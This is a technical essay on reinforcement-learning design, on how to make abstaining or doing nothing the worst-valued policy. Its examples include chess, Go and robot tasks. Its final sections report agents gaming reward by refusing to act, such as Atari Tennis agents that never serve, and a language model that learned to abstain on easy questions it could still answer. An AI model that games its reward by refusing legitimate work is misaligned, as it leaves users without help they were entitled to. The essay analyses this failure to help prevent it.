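*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends is a special case of shaping, which preserves the order of policies. Giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ) makes the extra reward exactly c. If every episode lasts exactly T steps, the constant adds c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) to every policy's return, so the order also stays the same.

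In most episodic tasks, though, the length varies. Murphy treats the end of an episode as an absorbing state that leads back to itself with a reward of 0. A designer who "adds 1 to every reward" normally leaves those zeros unchanged, so she has not added a constant everywhere. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, therefore require the potential to be 0 in terminal states, which rules out the potential −c/(1 − γ) that we just used.

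Without discounting, the constant adds c times the expected number of steps to a policy's value. The gardener takes one step if he picks the pear today and two steps otherwise, so his three policies move by different amounts:

| Policy | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pick | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick today | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait, then pick | −1 | 1 | 3 |

With c = −1, picking today becomes the best policy, but with c = 1 it becomes worse than every other policy, including never picking. The same problem arises when researchers infer rewards from people's preferences. In the method that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines, the preferences leave a constant undetermined, and in tasks of varying length the choice of constant can change whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy in the paper is to include the endless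 zero-reward steps after termination in the training data, which gives the learner a fixed reference point.

A negative constant lowers the return of the longest-lasting policies the most. If the null policy lasts longer than every other policy, a large enough negative constant will make it the worst. But if inaction ends the episode early, as it does for a lander that falls and crashes, the same constant makes inaction look better.

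Without a discount or a deadline, the total reward for never finishing can be infinite. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses a reward of 1 on every step to give infinite value to a policy that may never finish. The theory of stochastic shortest paths, which deals with reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost, relies on the opposite case. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) assumes that any deterministic policy that isn't certain to reach the goal has a value of −∞ from at least one state.

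If every step has a reward of −1 and the null policy never reaches the goal, abstaining is certainly worst, but its value is −∞, and a usable zero point must be finite. Measured against −∞, every policy with a finite value has an infinite gain, and the gain of another policy that never finishes is −∞ minus −∞, which is undefined.

### Sending abstention to a bad absorbing state

The most general construction changes where the null action leads. Let r_min be the lowest expected reward of any action in any state, and choose ρ ≤ r_min. Add an absorbing state z in which every action gives reward ρ. Then redefine ∅ so that taking it in any state gives reward ρ and leads to z.

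The proof that abstaining is now worst takes only a few lines. The null policy collects ρ at every step, so from every state

V^∅(s) = ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + … = ρ/(1 − γ).

At each step, any other policy collects either a reward from the original task, which averages at least r_min, or ρ. Its expected reward is at least ρ on every step, so its value is at least ρ/(1 − γ). The null action is also the worst choice at every step, because taking it once fixes the agent's value from then on at ρ/(1 − γ), and no other action has a lower value.

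With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the absorbing state must be worth −10. A single reward of −1 for abstaining, followed by zeros, is too small a penalty, even though −1 is the lowest reward in the task. Abstaining would then be worth −1, while a clumsy policy that earns −0.5 at every step is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, so the clumsy policy would have a gain of −4. A single reward of −10 followed by zeros does work, because it is worth the same as −1 at every step forever.

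*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* uses a larger penalty for a different job, testing whether an employee's logged actions fit an optimal plan. Its audit program penalises every alternative to those actions so heavily that no optimal plan would use one. The penalty is more than 2r*/(1 − γ), where r* is the largest reward in absolute terms. With our numbers, that threshold is 20. A penalty of 10 would not be enough because the task continues after the penalised action. An agent could take that action and still collect up to 0.9 × 10 = 9 later, while the permitted action might lead to −10. Only a penalty above 19 makes the penalised action worse in every case.

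If abstaining is worth more than r_min/(1 − γ), it may not be the worst option from every state. The lowest value in the can robot's table of six policies is 6.25, but if abstaining were worth that much, a robot on a low battery could do worse by searching once and then abstaining, which is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 6.25 = 5.125. In general, if abstaining is worth w in every state, the one-step test requires r(s, a) + γw ≥ w, or w ≤ r(s, a)/(1 − γ), for every action after which the agent can still abstain. The robot's lowest expected reward is −0.5, for searching on a low battery, so abstaining can be worth at most −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5.

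For abstaining to be worst, the step into z must also give a reward of ρ. With ρ = −1, a null action that kept an old reward of 1 on that step would be worth 1 − 9 = −8, which is better than −10. If episodes can end, ρ must also be at most 0, because the zeros after the end count as rewards. Suppose the rewards in a task lie between 1 and 5 and the designer sets ρ = 1. Abstaining is then worth 10, while an agent that finishes in one step with a reward of 1 gets only 1.

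The new value of abstaining also no longer reflects what would happen without the agent. In the grid world of Marklund and colleagues, that value would fall from about 7.8 to −10, and a positive gain would no longer show that deploying the agent was a good idea.

### Paying one constant for every null action

Sometimes the designer wants the world to carry on while the agent does nothing, so that the agent can still wait for a better moment. She can then leave the null action's transitions alone and change only its reward, to the same constant c in every state. This constant must be no higher than the lowest expected reward of any other action. If the task never ends, the null policy is worth c/(1 − γ), and the proof is again that no policy has an expected reward below c on any step. If every episode lasts T steps and there is no discounting, the null policy is worth cT.

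The null action's reward has to be set to a constant. Subtracting a constant from its existing rewards can fail. For example, in a two-step, undiscounted task that starts in state A, suppose the null action gives a reward of 3 in A and 0 in another state, B. It leaves the agent in A, while action a moves it to B. All other rewards are 0. Doing nothing twice gives a total reward of 6, so abstaining is the best policy.

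Subtracting 3 from every null reward makes the null action's reward 0 in A and −3 in B. No other action in either state now has a lower reward, but the null policy is still not the worst policy. Doing nothing twice is worth 0, while taking action a and then doing nothing is worth 0 − 3 = −3. The null policy stays in A, where the null reward was highest before the subtraction, while a policy that moves to B and does nothing there receives −3.

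Setting the null reward to −1 in both states avoids this. Doing nothing twice is then worth −2, taking a and then doing nothing is worth −1, and no policy is worth less than −2. Subtracting a larger number would also work, but the number depends on how long the task lasts. It has to be at least 6 over two steps, and at least 3T over T steps if the null action also leaves the agent in B. Penalties that large cause problems, for instance when a training program clips large rewards.

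This construction also fails when inaction ends the episode early. Suppose c = −1. A lander that does nothing crashes after three steps and gets −3, while one that hovers uselessly for ten steps at −1 each gets −10. Abstaining is worst only if the designer keeps penalizing it after the crash, which amounts to adding the bad absorbing state again.

The gardener can still wait, but he now loses more by waiting. If the penalty for each null action is 0.2, waiting and then picking is worth 0.8, which is still better than picking today. If the penalty is 0.6, waiting and then picking is worth only 0.4, so he should pick today. The null policy is the worst in both cases, at −0.4 and −1.2.

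### Counting an unfinished episode as the worst result

In many tasks, only the result matters. A game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and a delivery either arrives or doesn't. In these tasks, the designer can leave the actions unchanged and relabel the outcomes so that an episode the agent forfeits or never finishes counts as the worst result.

Suppose the agent is rewarded only for the final result, without discounting, and let u_min be the reward for the worst result. The value of any policy is an average of the rewards for its possible results, so it can't be below u_min. If the null policy is certain to end in a result with reward u_min, it has minimal value. This holds from every state if the null policy is certain to end that way from every state.

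For the gardener, this means counting a rotten pear as −1 instead of 0. Never picking is then worth −1 from either state. Waiting and then picking is still worth 1, because the gardener loses value only if the pear rots, not each time they use the null action.

In reward shaping, if the potential isn't zero where an episode ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) is left over, and it depends on the final state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the one that can change the optimal policy. Marek Grześ had already described the problem, and *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that his analysis also covers tasks whose episodes end at different times. People who use shaping want to remove the leftover term, but we can use it to penalize not finishing by giving the state "unfinished" a negative potential.

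Relabelling depends on several conditions:

- The null policy must be certain to fail. Suppose that in one game out of ten the opponent gives up first, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A player who never moves then averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is better than losing on purpose. The rules would have to count a player who never moves as the loser even when the opponent gives up.
- There must be a deadline, because otherwise an episode can remain unfinished for ever without receiving a result.
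- Discounting has to go. With γ = 0.9, a loss of −1 that arrives after 50 steps is worth about −0.005 at the start. A player who stalls until the deadline would then do far better than one who loses on the second move.

Relabelling can also change which policy is best, if good policies sometimes fail to finish. Suppose an ambitious policy earns 1 nine times out of ten and runs out of time otherwise, while a cautious policy always earns 0.85. If running out of time counts as 0, the ambitious policy is worth 0.9, so it is better. If running out of time counts as −1, the ambitious policy is worth 0.8, and the cautious one is better. The designer should decide whether running out of time is as bad as the worst result before she relabels it.

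### Adding an abstain action or overwriting the null action

When a task already has a null action, the designer can either change what that action does or leave it unchanged and add a new action, "abstain". The choice affects the optimal value V*.

Suppose the new action leads to the bad absorbing state and is worth w = ρ/(1 − γ). In the original task, V* is the only solution of the optimality equation

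V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ].

In the modified MDP, the agent chooses between w and the same expression:

V(s) = max{ w, max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ] }.

No policy in the original task is worth less than w, so V*(s) ≥ w in every state. If we put V* into the new equation, abstaining never beats the best other action, so the equation holds. With γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the optimal value is still V*. Every policy that never abstains keeps its old value, because the part of the process it uses has not changed.

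The result depends on how low the new action's value is. The null action in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* gives a reward of 0 forever, so it raises the optimal value of any state where every other action has a negative value.

Overwriting gives no such guarantee. Suppose we change the gardener's null action so that using it ends the episode with a loss of −1. Abstaining is now worst, but he can no longer wait for the pear to ripen. His best option is to pick it today, so V* from s falls from 1 to 0.5. If we had instead added a separate abstain action with the same loss, waiting and then picking would still be worth 1.

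The table below shows the same contrast for the can robot. In one version, the robot has a new abstain action worth −5, and waiting still has a reward of 1. In the other, we set the reward for waiting to −0.5, the highest constant that makes waiting forever the worst option from either battery level. All values in the table are for a robot that starts with a high battery.

| On a high battery | On a low battery | Abstain action added | Reward for waiting overwritten |
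|---|---|---|---|
| search | recharge | 13.79 | 13.79 |
| search | wait | 11.82 | −0.45 |
| wait | wait | 10.00 | −5.00 |
| wait | recharge | 10.00 | −5.00 |
| wait | search | 10.00 | −5.00 |
| search | search | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| abstain | abstain | −5.00 | – |

Overwriting doesn't lower V* here, because the best policy never waits. But it lowers the value of the previously second-best policy so much that it now ranks below the policy of searching until the robot's battery runs flat.

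Adding an action has its own drawback, because the old kind of idleness survives. A robot that waits for ever now has a gain of 15 and a normalised score of 15/18.79, or about 0.80. If the score is meant to show how much useful work a robot does, 0.80 for standing still is absurd. The designer has to decide whether abstaining and waiting for ever are different choices in her task. They may well be for a trader, since holding shares is an investment decision and closing the account isn't. The distinction is harder to defend for a robot with only one job.

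### Choosing a construction for the task

Relabelling suits episodic tasks that reward only the result, provided that they have a deadline and no discounting. It adds no penalty for waiting, and the designer needs to know only the range of possible results. If the task has no null action, the designer first has to add one.

Episodic tasks that also give rewards along the way need the absorbing state. Without discounting, a fixed penalty for abstaining may not make abstaining from the start the worst policy. Take a maze with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 100 steps, where the lowest possible total is −100. If abstaining ends the episode with a reward of −100, an agent that abstains at once gets −100, but one that wanders for 50 steps first gets −150. The agent should instead stay in the absorbing state and receive −1 per step until the deadline, so that abstaining after 50 steps adds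 only another −50. The state then has to include the time, which is the standard way to turn a task with a fixed deadline into an ordinary MDP, as Guo and colleagues mention.

For continuing tasks with a discount, the safest choice is to add an abstain action with value r_min/(1 − γ), since this preserves V* and the value of every existing policy. A constant null reward makes more sense if the designer wants to count waiting forever as abstention but still allow short waits. She should then check how often the original task's optimal policy waits, because each wait will lower its return.

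In a two-player task, if the opponent follows a fixed policy, its moves are part of the transition probabilities and the task is an ordinary MDP. But abstaining might be worst against one opponent and not against another. A forfeit rule avoids this problem by giving a player who abstains the lowest result whatever the opponent does. In a game like chess that result would be a loss, and in Tennis a timer on the serve could trigger the forfeit. Shaping is no more useful here than in single-agent tasks. Lu (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proves that it does not change the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies where no player can do better by switching alone.

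If one player's win is the other's loss, the designer also has to give the opponent a win when a player forfeits, or the players' interests will no longer be exactly opposed. When players take turns, adding a right to forfeit doesn't change the value of the game under best play, because a player can't do worse than lose by playing on. When they move at the same time, both may abstain at once. If both then lost, their interests would no longer be exactly opposed, and if they drew, abstaining would be better than losing, so the rules need a way to decide which player abstained first.

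## The knowledge of the task that the construction needs: chess and other games

To make abstaining the worst option, a designer needs facts about the task that the definition of an MDP doesn't provide. She has to know which outcome is worst, how low the reward can go, what the environment does while the agent abstains, whether waiting is ever useful, and what score an unfinished episode gets. Some mistakes about these facts bring back negative gains, while others keep every gain non-negative but change the task or make the scores hard to interpret.

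### What a wrong belief does

The worst outcome matters most when the designer relabels results. Suppose she gives a courier robot 1 for delivering a parcel and −1 for failing to, and counts never leaving the depot as a failure. If knocking someone over scores −50, a careless robot can do much worse than an idle one. She could score idleness far below every other possible outcome, but that would make the scale much less useful. For example, suppose a game has results of 1, 0 and −1, abstaining counts as −10, and the best policy always wins. On a normalised scale from 0 for abstaining to 1 for the best policy, a player who loses every game scores (−1 + 10)/(1 + 10), or about 0.82.

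The absorbing-state construction needs a lower bound on the reward at each step. Past records are a poor guide because they mostly come from agents that were trying to do well. If the lowest reward on record is −1 and γ = 0.9, the designer will make abstaining worth −10. If an untried action brings −1.5 every time, a policy that repeats it is worth −15 and has a gain of −5. Some tasks have no lower bound. A trader who sells borrowed shares has to buy them back later, and the price can rise without limit. The designer would first have to cap the losses, for instance by closing the account once it has lost a fixed sum.

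If an agent sends no move, its clock may run down, its opponent may get an extra turn, or the program that runs the game may wait forever. In the last case, someone has to add a time limit.

A designer who wrongly thinks waiting is useless may make the null action a forfeit, which would stop the gardener from letting his pear ripen. If she wrongly thinks waiting is useful, she may let an idle policy score fairly well, as the can robot did when it scored 0.80 for standing still.

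The score for an unfinished episode can decide whether a policy has a positive or a negative gain, as chess shows.

### Four ways to do nothing in chess

Chess has only three results, so the worst outcome and the lowest reward are easy to find. With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, no policy can be worth less than −1. But chess has no null action, so the designer has to invent one. She has at least four candidates, and the international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2023) cover most of them.

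One candidate for the null action in chess is to make no move and let the clock run out. Each player has a limited amount of time, which runs down during that player's turns. Under FIDE's *Article 6*, a player who runs out of time loses, unless the opponent could not give checkmate by any possible series of legal moves, in which case the game is a draw. A player whose opponent has only a king left can therefore stop moving and still get half a point.

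Abstaining still has minimal value under this exception. It is worth 0 instead of −1, but V_min is also 0 in that position because a player can't lose on the board to a lone king. The player could do worse only by committing an offence such as bringing a phone to the game, which no ordinary model of chess includes.

The case where neither player ever moves is more awkward. White's clock starts at the scheduled time and Black's doesn't start until White has moved, so White runs out of time and Black wins by doing nothing.

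Resigning avoids this, because it doesn't depend on the opponent. Under Article 5 of FIDE's Laws, a player who resigns loses at once, with the same exception for an opponent who can't possibly give checkmate. In *Questions & Answers n. 4, November 2021* (Escafre, 2021), the arbiter Elena Polovina asks what should happen if a child with a king and a queen resigns to an opponent with only a king. She notes that running out of time there would clearly be a draw, and under the current Laws resigning is a draw too. Resigning still differs from silence in practice, because a crashed program can run out of time but can't resign.

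Pressing the clock without moving is the closest thing to an ordinary null action. FIDE's *Article 7* treats this as an illegal move. The first time, the opponent gets two extra minutes and the player still has to make a legal move. The second time, the player loses, again with the same exception. But in rapid and blitz games with limited supervision, a pass stands if the arbiter doesn't step in and the opponent replies without objecting.

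Software may use other rules. In the Farama Foundation's chess environment, the first illegal move ends the game, with −1 for the offender and 0 for the opponent, who would get 1 for a normal win. A player about to be checkmated can therefore make an illegal move to deny the opponent the win without scoring any lower. The environment's observations don't include a clock, so a designer who expects a player to lose on time for not moving would have to add one.

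The last candidate is to do nothing until a move limit ends the game. An agent that never moves always draws if the program that runs the games skips the agent's turn whenever it gives no move, leaves the board unchanged, and records a draw after 200 skipped turns.

FIDE's *Article 9* also ends some long games in draws, but a silent player can't use it because its rules count only moves that the players actually made. The game is automatically a draw if the same position has appeared five times, or if each player has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move, unless the last move gives checkmate. A player can claim a draw earlier, after three appearances or 50 moves each. The nearest legal equivalent of silence is to move a knight out and back repeatedly, but an opponent can restart the 75-move count with any capture or pawn move while preparing an attack.

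If a player has no legal move and the king is not under attack, the position is stalemate and the game is a draw. The player gets half a point, rather than the zero they would get for not moving when they had a legal move.

### A weak player against no player

Consider a weak player who wins 5% of games, draws 15% and loses 80%. On the scale of 1, 0 and −1, this player is worth

0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.80 × (−1) = −0.75.

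Whether that is better than doing nothing depends on which null action the designer chose. The table is for a game at its starting position, with an opponent who keeps playing.

| Meaning of "do nothing" | Result | Value of abstaining | Weak player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the clock run out | Loss | −1 | 0.25 |
| Resign | Loss | −1 | 0.25 |
| Press the clock without moving, twice | Loss | −1 | 0.25 |
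| Stay silent until a move limit | Draw | 0 | −0.75 |

Abstaining beats playing by 0.75 if it counts as a draw, but loses to playing by 0.25 if it counts as a loss. The player is equally good in both cases, so two researchers with the same game records could reach opposite conclusions about whether the player does better than abstaining.

Both versions are valid MDPs. They can have the same board positions, legal moves and rewards for winning, drawing and losing, and differ only in where the null action leads. The designer's choice between them depends on what the comparison is for. If she wants to compare the program with a player who never turns up, a loss is the natural choice. If she added the move limit only to save computing time, she probably never meant doing nothing to earn a draw.

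When abstaining counts as a draw, a player has a positive gain only if it wins more often than it loses. This is probably impossible against a perfect opponent. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, report a widely held hypothesis that chess is a draw with best play on both sides. If so, even a perfect player has a gain of zero from the start, and the normalised score is undefined. If abstaining counts as a loss, the perfect player gains 1 and the score is defined.

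### Passing once and passing always

Chess programs already use a null action, but only while searching for a move. A program searches a tree of moves and replies, and it can stop examining a position once it finds that the position is so good for one side that the other side would have avoided it. The null-move heuristic is a quick way to find such positions. The program simulates a pass by the side to move, then searches less deeply than it normally would. If that side is still doing well enough after passing, the program assumes that some real move would be at least as good and stops examining the position.

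David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, state the assumption behind this. In every position, doing nothing would not be the best choice even if the rules allowed it. If Q(s, a) is the value of move a with good play afterwards, then roughly

the largest Q(s, a) over all legal moves a ≥ Q(s, ∅).

This is much weaker than the claim that passing is the worst choice, which requires Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, ∅) for every legal move a. The heuristic requires only one legal move that is at least as good as passing.

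The starting position shows how much these claims differ. Tomašev and colleagues had DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero play against itself with one minute per move. White's expected score was 50.8%, counting a draw as half a win. The two sides start as mirror images, so if White could pass on the first move, Black would get that small advantage and White's expected score would fall to 49.2%. That is a drop of 1.6 percentage points, or 0.032 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is far smaller than the drop from leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing.

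A single pass in chess does little harm, but always passing loses to any opponent who knows the four-move checkmate. If Black never moves, White can advance the king's pawn, bring out the queen and a bishop, and give checkmate by taking the pawn diagonally in front of Black's king. A designer can't conclude from the success of the null-move heuristic that passing is worst at every step, but gains can be non-negative even if it isn't.

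Even the heuristic's weaker assumption sometimes fails. Suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5, with nothing else on the board. The pawns block each other, and each king protects its own pawn while attacking the other one. Whoever has to move must leave their own pawn unprotected and loses the game. This is called zugzwang, a position in which every legal move makes things worse.

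With White to move, the true value for White is −1. A null-move search lets White pass, so Black has to give way, and the search can return 1, which is the largest possible error. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu write that zugzwang is rare in the middle of a game but fairly common near the end, especially when a side has only a king and pawns. Programs therefore avoid null moves in such endings.

Their own remedy is to check the null-move search when it suggests stopping, by continuing with a normal search one move shallower, counting each side's moves separately. If this shows that the position is not good enough, the program treats it as zugzwang and searches again at full depth. On 138 test positions, searched to a depth of ten moves counted the same way, this version examined 1.45 billion positions and solved 71. The standard version with the same reduction in null-move depth examined only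 0.86 billion but solved 65. A more cautious standard version examined 1.89 billion and solved 66, and the checked version scored 68.5 out of 100 in games against it. The test sets left out positions in which either side had only a king and pawns, so those counts mostly reflect fewer tactical mistakes and are little evidence of how well the check handles zugzwang.

Zugzwang also matters to a designer who wants to add a real pass to chess as the null action. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes a pass in zugzwang as an unfair advantage. In the example above, if both players could pass, neither would ever move, and the game would be a draw, raising White's optimal value from −1 to 0. The pass would therefore change the game, although the designer wanted only a point of reference. Using resignation as the null action would avoid this, because players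 can already resign.

The usefulness of passing varies between games. According to *Learning to Play*, zugzwang plays a bigger role in Othello, and programs for that game either leave out null moves or use them differently.

### Passing in Go

Passing is legal in Go, and the game normally ends when both players pass in succession. Towards the end, passing is the best move when the only other moves left are inside a player's own territory. Under Japanese rules, each extra stone placed there loses the player a point. Worse, a player who fills the last empty spaces inside their own group of stones lets the opponent capture the whole group.

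Yet a player who always passes loses to any opponent who places even one stone and then passes, because the opponent gets the whole board. Go is like the gardener's pear in this respect. Turning every pass into a forfeit would remove the normal way to end a game, so the designer should keep passing as it is and treat resignation as the way to abstain.

The choice of reward also matters in Go. If only winning and losing count, always passing against a competent opponent is worth −1, and no policy can be worth less. If the reward is the margin in points, passing may not be the worst policy. Under Japanese rules, captured stones add to the opponent's score, so a player who keeps throwing away stones that the opponent can capture without replying loses by more than one who only passes. If both players pass from the start, White wins on an empty board, because White normally receives extra points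 for moving second.

### Changing what a draw is worth

The weak chess player's gain was negative because doing nothing earned a draw, so one possible response is to make draws worth less. FIDE's standard scoring gives one point for a win and half a point for a draw, but event organisers can choose another system, such as the familiar three points for a win and one for a draw. If that system is rescaled so that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a draw is worth −1/3. The table also includes an extreme rule under which a draw counts as a loss.

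| Scoring | Value of a draw | Weak player's value | Gain if abstaining is a draw | Gain if abstaining is a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–½–0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3–1–0 | −0.33 | −0.80 | −0.47 | 0.20 |
| Draw counts as a loss | −1 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The 3–1–0 system makes abstaining less attractive but doesn't make it the worst option. With standard scoring, a player has to win as often as it loses to match a guaranteed draw. With 3–1–0, it has to win half as often as it loses. The weak player wins only one game for every sixteen losses, so it still does better with the guaranteed draw. Counting every draw as a loss solves the problem, but it also makes a draw against a much stronger opponent worth no more than a loss from a blunder on the second move. Scoring only abstentions as losses is a far smaller change.

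Another proposal is to count stalemate as a win for the side that forces it, as in shatranj, a forerunner of modern chess. Tomašev and colleagues tested this rule as one of nine changes to chess. Its effect on a weak player depends on who gets stalemated. Suppose 5% of the weak player's games end in stalemate. If it is the side without a legal move in all of them, its losses rise to 85% and its value falls to −0.80. If it accidentally stalemates its opponent in all of them, its wins rise to 10% and its value becomes −0.70.

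Under the rule, a player who has no legal move loses, just as a player who refuses to move does. But the rule affects only draws by stalemate, so a silent player who reaches a move limit still gets a draw, and the designer would still have to decide how to score silence. In all nine variants, draws became more common when AlphaZero had longer to think. Tomašev and colleagues take this as a sign that the starting position may be a draw in those variants too.

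### Learning the minimal value

When the designer can't work out the worst outcome from the rules, they could try to estimate V_min by training an agent to get as little reward as possible. This would be unnecessary in chess with resignation, because resigning at the start is already worth −1. The estimate could be informative in a task such as running a power grid, where nobody can list every way to cause a blackout.

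Ordinary training doesn't provide the knowledge of terrible moves that the construction needs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* explains that policy gradients, a common class of training methods, learn only from the moves that the program actually tries. Once a move's probability reaches zero, the program never tries it again, so no later update can bring it back. A program that has learned to play well therefore has little experience of terrible moves. A program trained to lose may likewise settle on one way of losing and never find a worse one.

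The estimate therefore tends to be too high. Every policy that training finds has a value of at least V_min, but the lowest value found may be above V_min. If the designer sets the value of abstaining to the lowest value found, some undiscovered policy may still have a negative gain. A bound that follows from the rules or the reward function doesn't have this problem, even if it is much lower than necessary.

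An action's average reward is harder to estimate when the action has a small chance of causing an enormous loss. To be 95% sure that the loss happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher needs about 30,000 attempts without seeing it. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a loss of 1,000 lowers the action's average reward by 0.1. Running 30,000 attempts may be easy in a simulator, but nobody would allow even one on a real power grid.

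Games take little computing to simulate, but training an agent to play them can take a lot. For each variant of chess, Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps, with 4,096 positions in each step. Learning to lose might take much less work against a strong opponent, which will usually take a free queen. It could be very hard against an opponent that is also trying to lose, because without resignation the agent has to force that opponent to give checkmate. So the designer also has to choose an opponent for the estimate to be meaningful, and a new opponent may require a new estimate.

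Training also can't determine how silence should be scored. If the program that runs the games records silence as a draw, an agent that minimises reward will learn to lose on purpose, because a loss gives −1 and silence gives 0. The designer will then know that silence isn't the worst option under the current scoring, but she can't learn from further games whether she should have scored it as a loss.

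## When abstaining is left too attractive, and how to detect it

A beginner at tennis loses most points. If each lost point scores −1 and refusing to play scores 0, the beginner scores best by refusing to play. A learning program in the same position may also stop playing, and then it misses the practice that would have raised its score above 0. This can happen whenever V^∅ is higher than the value of the agent's early, clumsy play, even if a skilled policy would be worth far more than either.

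### How an agent learns to do nothing

Suppose an agent decides at every step whether to serve, and it wins 10% of the points it starts. If the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, serving has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Not serving has a reward of 0. If the agent serves with probability x, its average reward is −0.8x.

Policy-gradient methods don't usually adjust x directly. They adjust a number v, where x = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), in the direction that raises the average reward. The size of each adjustment is proportional to

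−0.8 × x(1 − x).

The factor x(1 − x) is 0.25 for an agent that serves half the time, but only about 0.0001 for one that serves once in 10,000 steps. The agent therefore moves away from serving quickly at first and then ever more slowly. With one decision per update and a step size of 1, training goes roughly like this:

| Updates | Probability of serving | Serves so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
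| 135 | 1% | 7 |
| 1,270 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 12,500 | 0.01% | 13 |

Each tenfold increase in training adds only about three serves, so an agent that needs several hundred points of practice won't get that practice. Even if it became unbeatable after 12,500 updates, it would need about 10,000 more updates before it served half the time again. Its average reward has risen from −0.4 to almost 0, which looks like progress on a graph.

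Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found the same mechanism in language models. Their scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average.

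In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy test questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of these questions right, so it had not lost the ability to solve them. The hard questions caused the drop, since the median stayed at 1.000 in a control run without their reward signal. According to the paper's theory, a model with a separate adjustable number for each question would keep answering the easy ones. Real models share parameters between questions, so penalizing a model for answering hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones.

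The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier version, can't be relied on to prevent this. Che and colleagues prove that its pull contains the same factor x(1 − x), so it fades along with the reward signal. The collapse isn't always permanent, though. A larger model with 7 billion parameters almost stopped answering for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, although the researchers ran this experiment only once.

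Some training methods sample several attempts at the same task and learn from the differences in reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that if every attempt gets the same reward, there is no update. For the agent that serves once in 10,000 steps, 99.8% of groups of 16 decisions would contain no serve. Discarding those groups and sampling new ones doesn't help much, because the expected learning per attempt from the reward stays the same.

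As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. Developers apply the threshold for abstaining only when people use the model. In their experiments with the small model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. Abstaining is still worth 0 in use, which suits a developer who wants honest refusals, but the model can't settle into abstaining during training.

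### Tennis without serving

In the single-player version of Atari Tennis, the agent has to press FIRE to start every new point, according to the Farama Foundation, so it can halt the match between points by not pressing it. The score is the number of points won minus the number lost, so an agent that never serves scores 0. That is halfway between the worst possible score, −24, and the best, 24, which requires winning six games without losing a point.

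*The Arcade Learning Environment* reported the problem in 2012. In Tennis, avoiding negative rewards is simple, while winning a point requires fairly elaborate behaviour. After 5,000 training games, five versions of a standard learning program scored between −0.1 and −0.2. Random play scored −24.0, and the best agent that only repeated one action scored 0.0. The paper states that the no-action baseline did best "by essentially refusing to play", and that the software needs a time limit because an agent could otherwise make a game last for ever by not serving.

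Refusing to play was also the best baseline in Double Dunk, a basketball game, but the learning programs did not discover it. They scored between −13.1 and −23.2, whereas doing nothing would have scored 0. A high V^∅ therefore makes passivity attractive but does not guarantee that an agent will find it.

Two planning programs in the same paper could simulate the game before choosing an action. One examined every sequence of actions but could look ahead only about a third of a second, which is probably too short to see that a serve will lead to a lost point. It scored −23.8 in Tennis. The other looked further along promising sequences and scored 2.8. An agent has to connect serving with losing before it can learn to avoid serving, so a short-sighted agent may keep playing badly.

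Several later programs also finished at or near 0. The scores in the first five rows of the table below come from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, a program that learns its own model of a game and uses it to plan. The next two rows come from *Agent57* (2020), and the last two from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

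| Player | Tennis | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −23.84 | −229 |
| Human | −8.27 | 6,464 |
| Ape-X | 24.00 | −1 |
| R2D2 | −0.10 | 0 |
| MuZero | 0.00 | 0 |
| Agent57 | 23.84 | 18,756 |
| R2D2 with a bandit | 24.00 | 0 |
| PPO | −1 | −2 |
| Dreamer | −3 | 0 |

MuZero's average of exactly 0.00 is what an agent that never serves would get. A player who won half its points would be unlikely to finish level in every match. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports scores of −23 and 0 for two versions of MuZero, each with a spread of 0. These numbers strongly suggest a refusal to serve but don't prove it, because none of these tables includes a count of serves. *The Arcade Learning Environment* is the only one of these papers known to describe the refusal directly.

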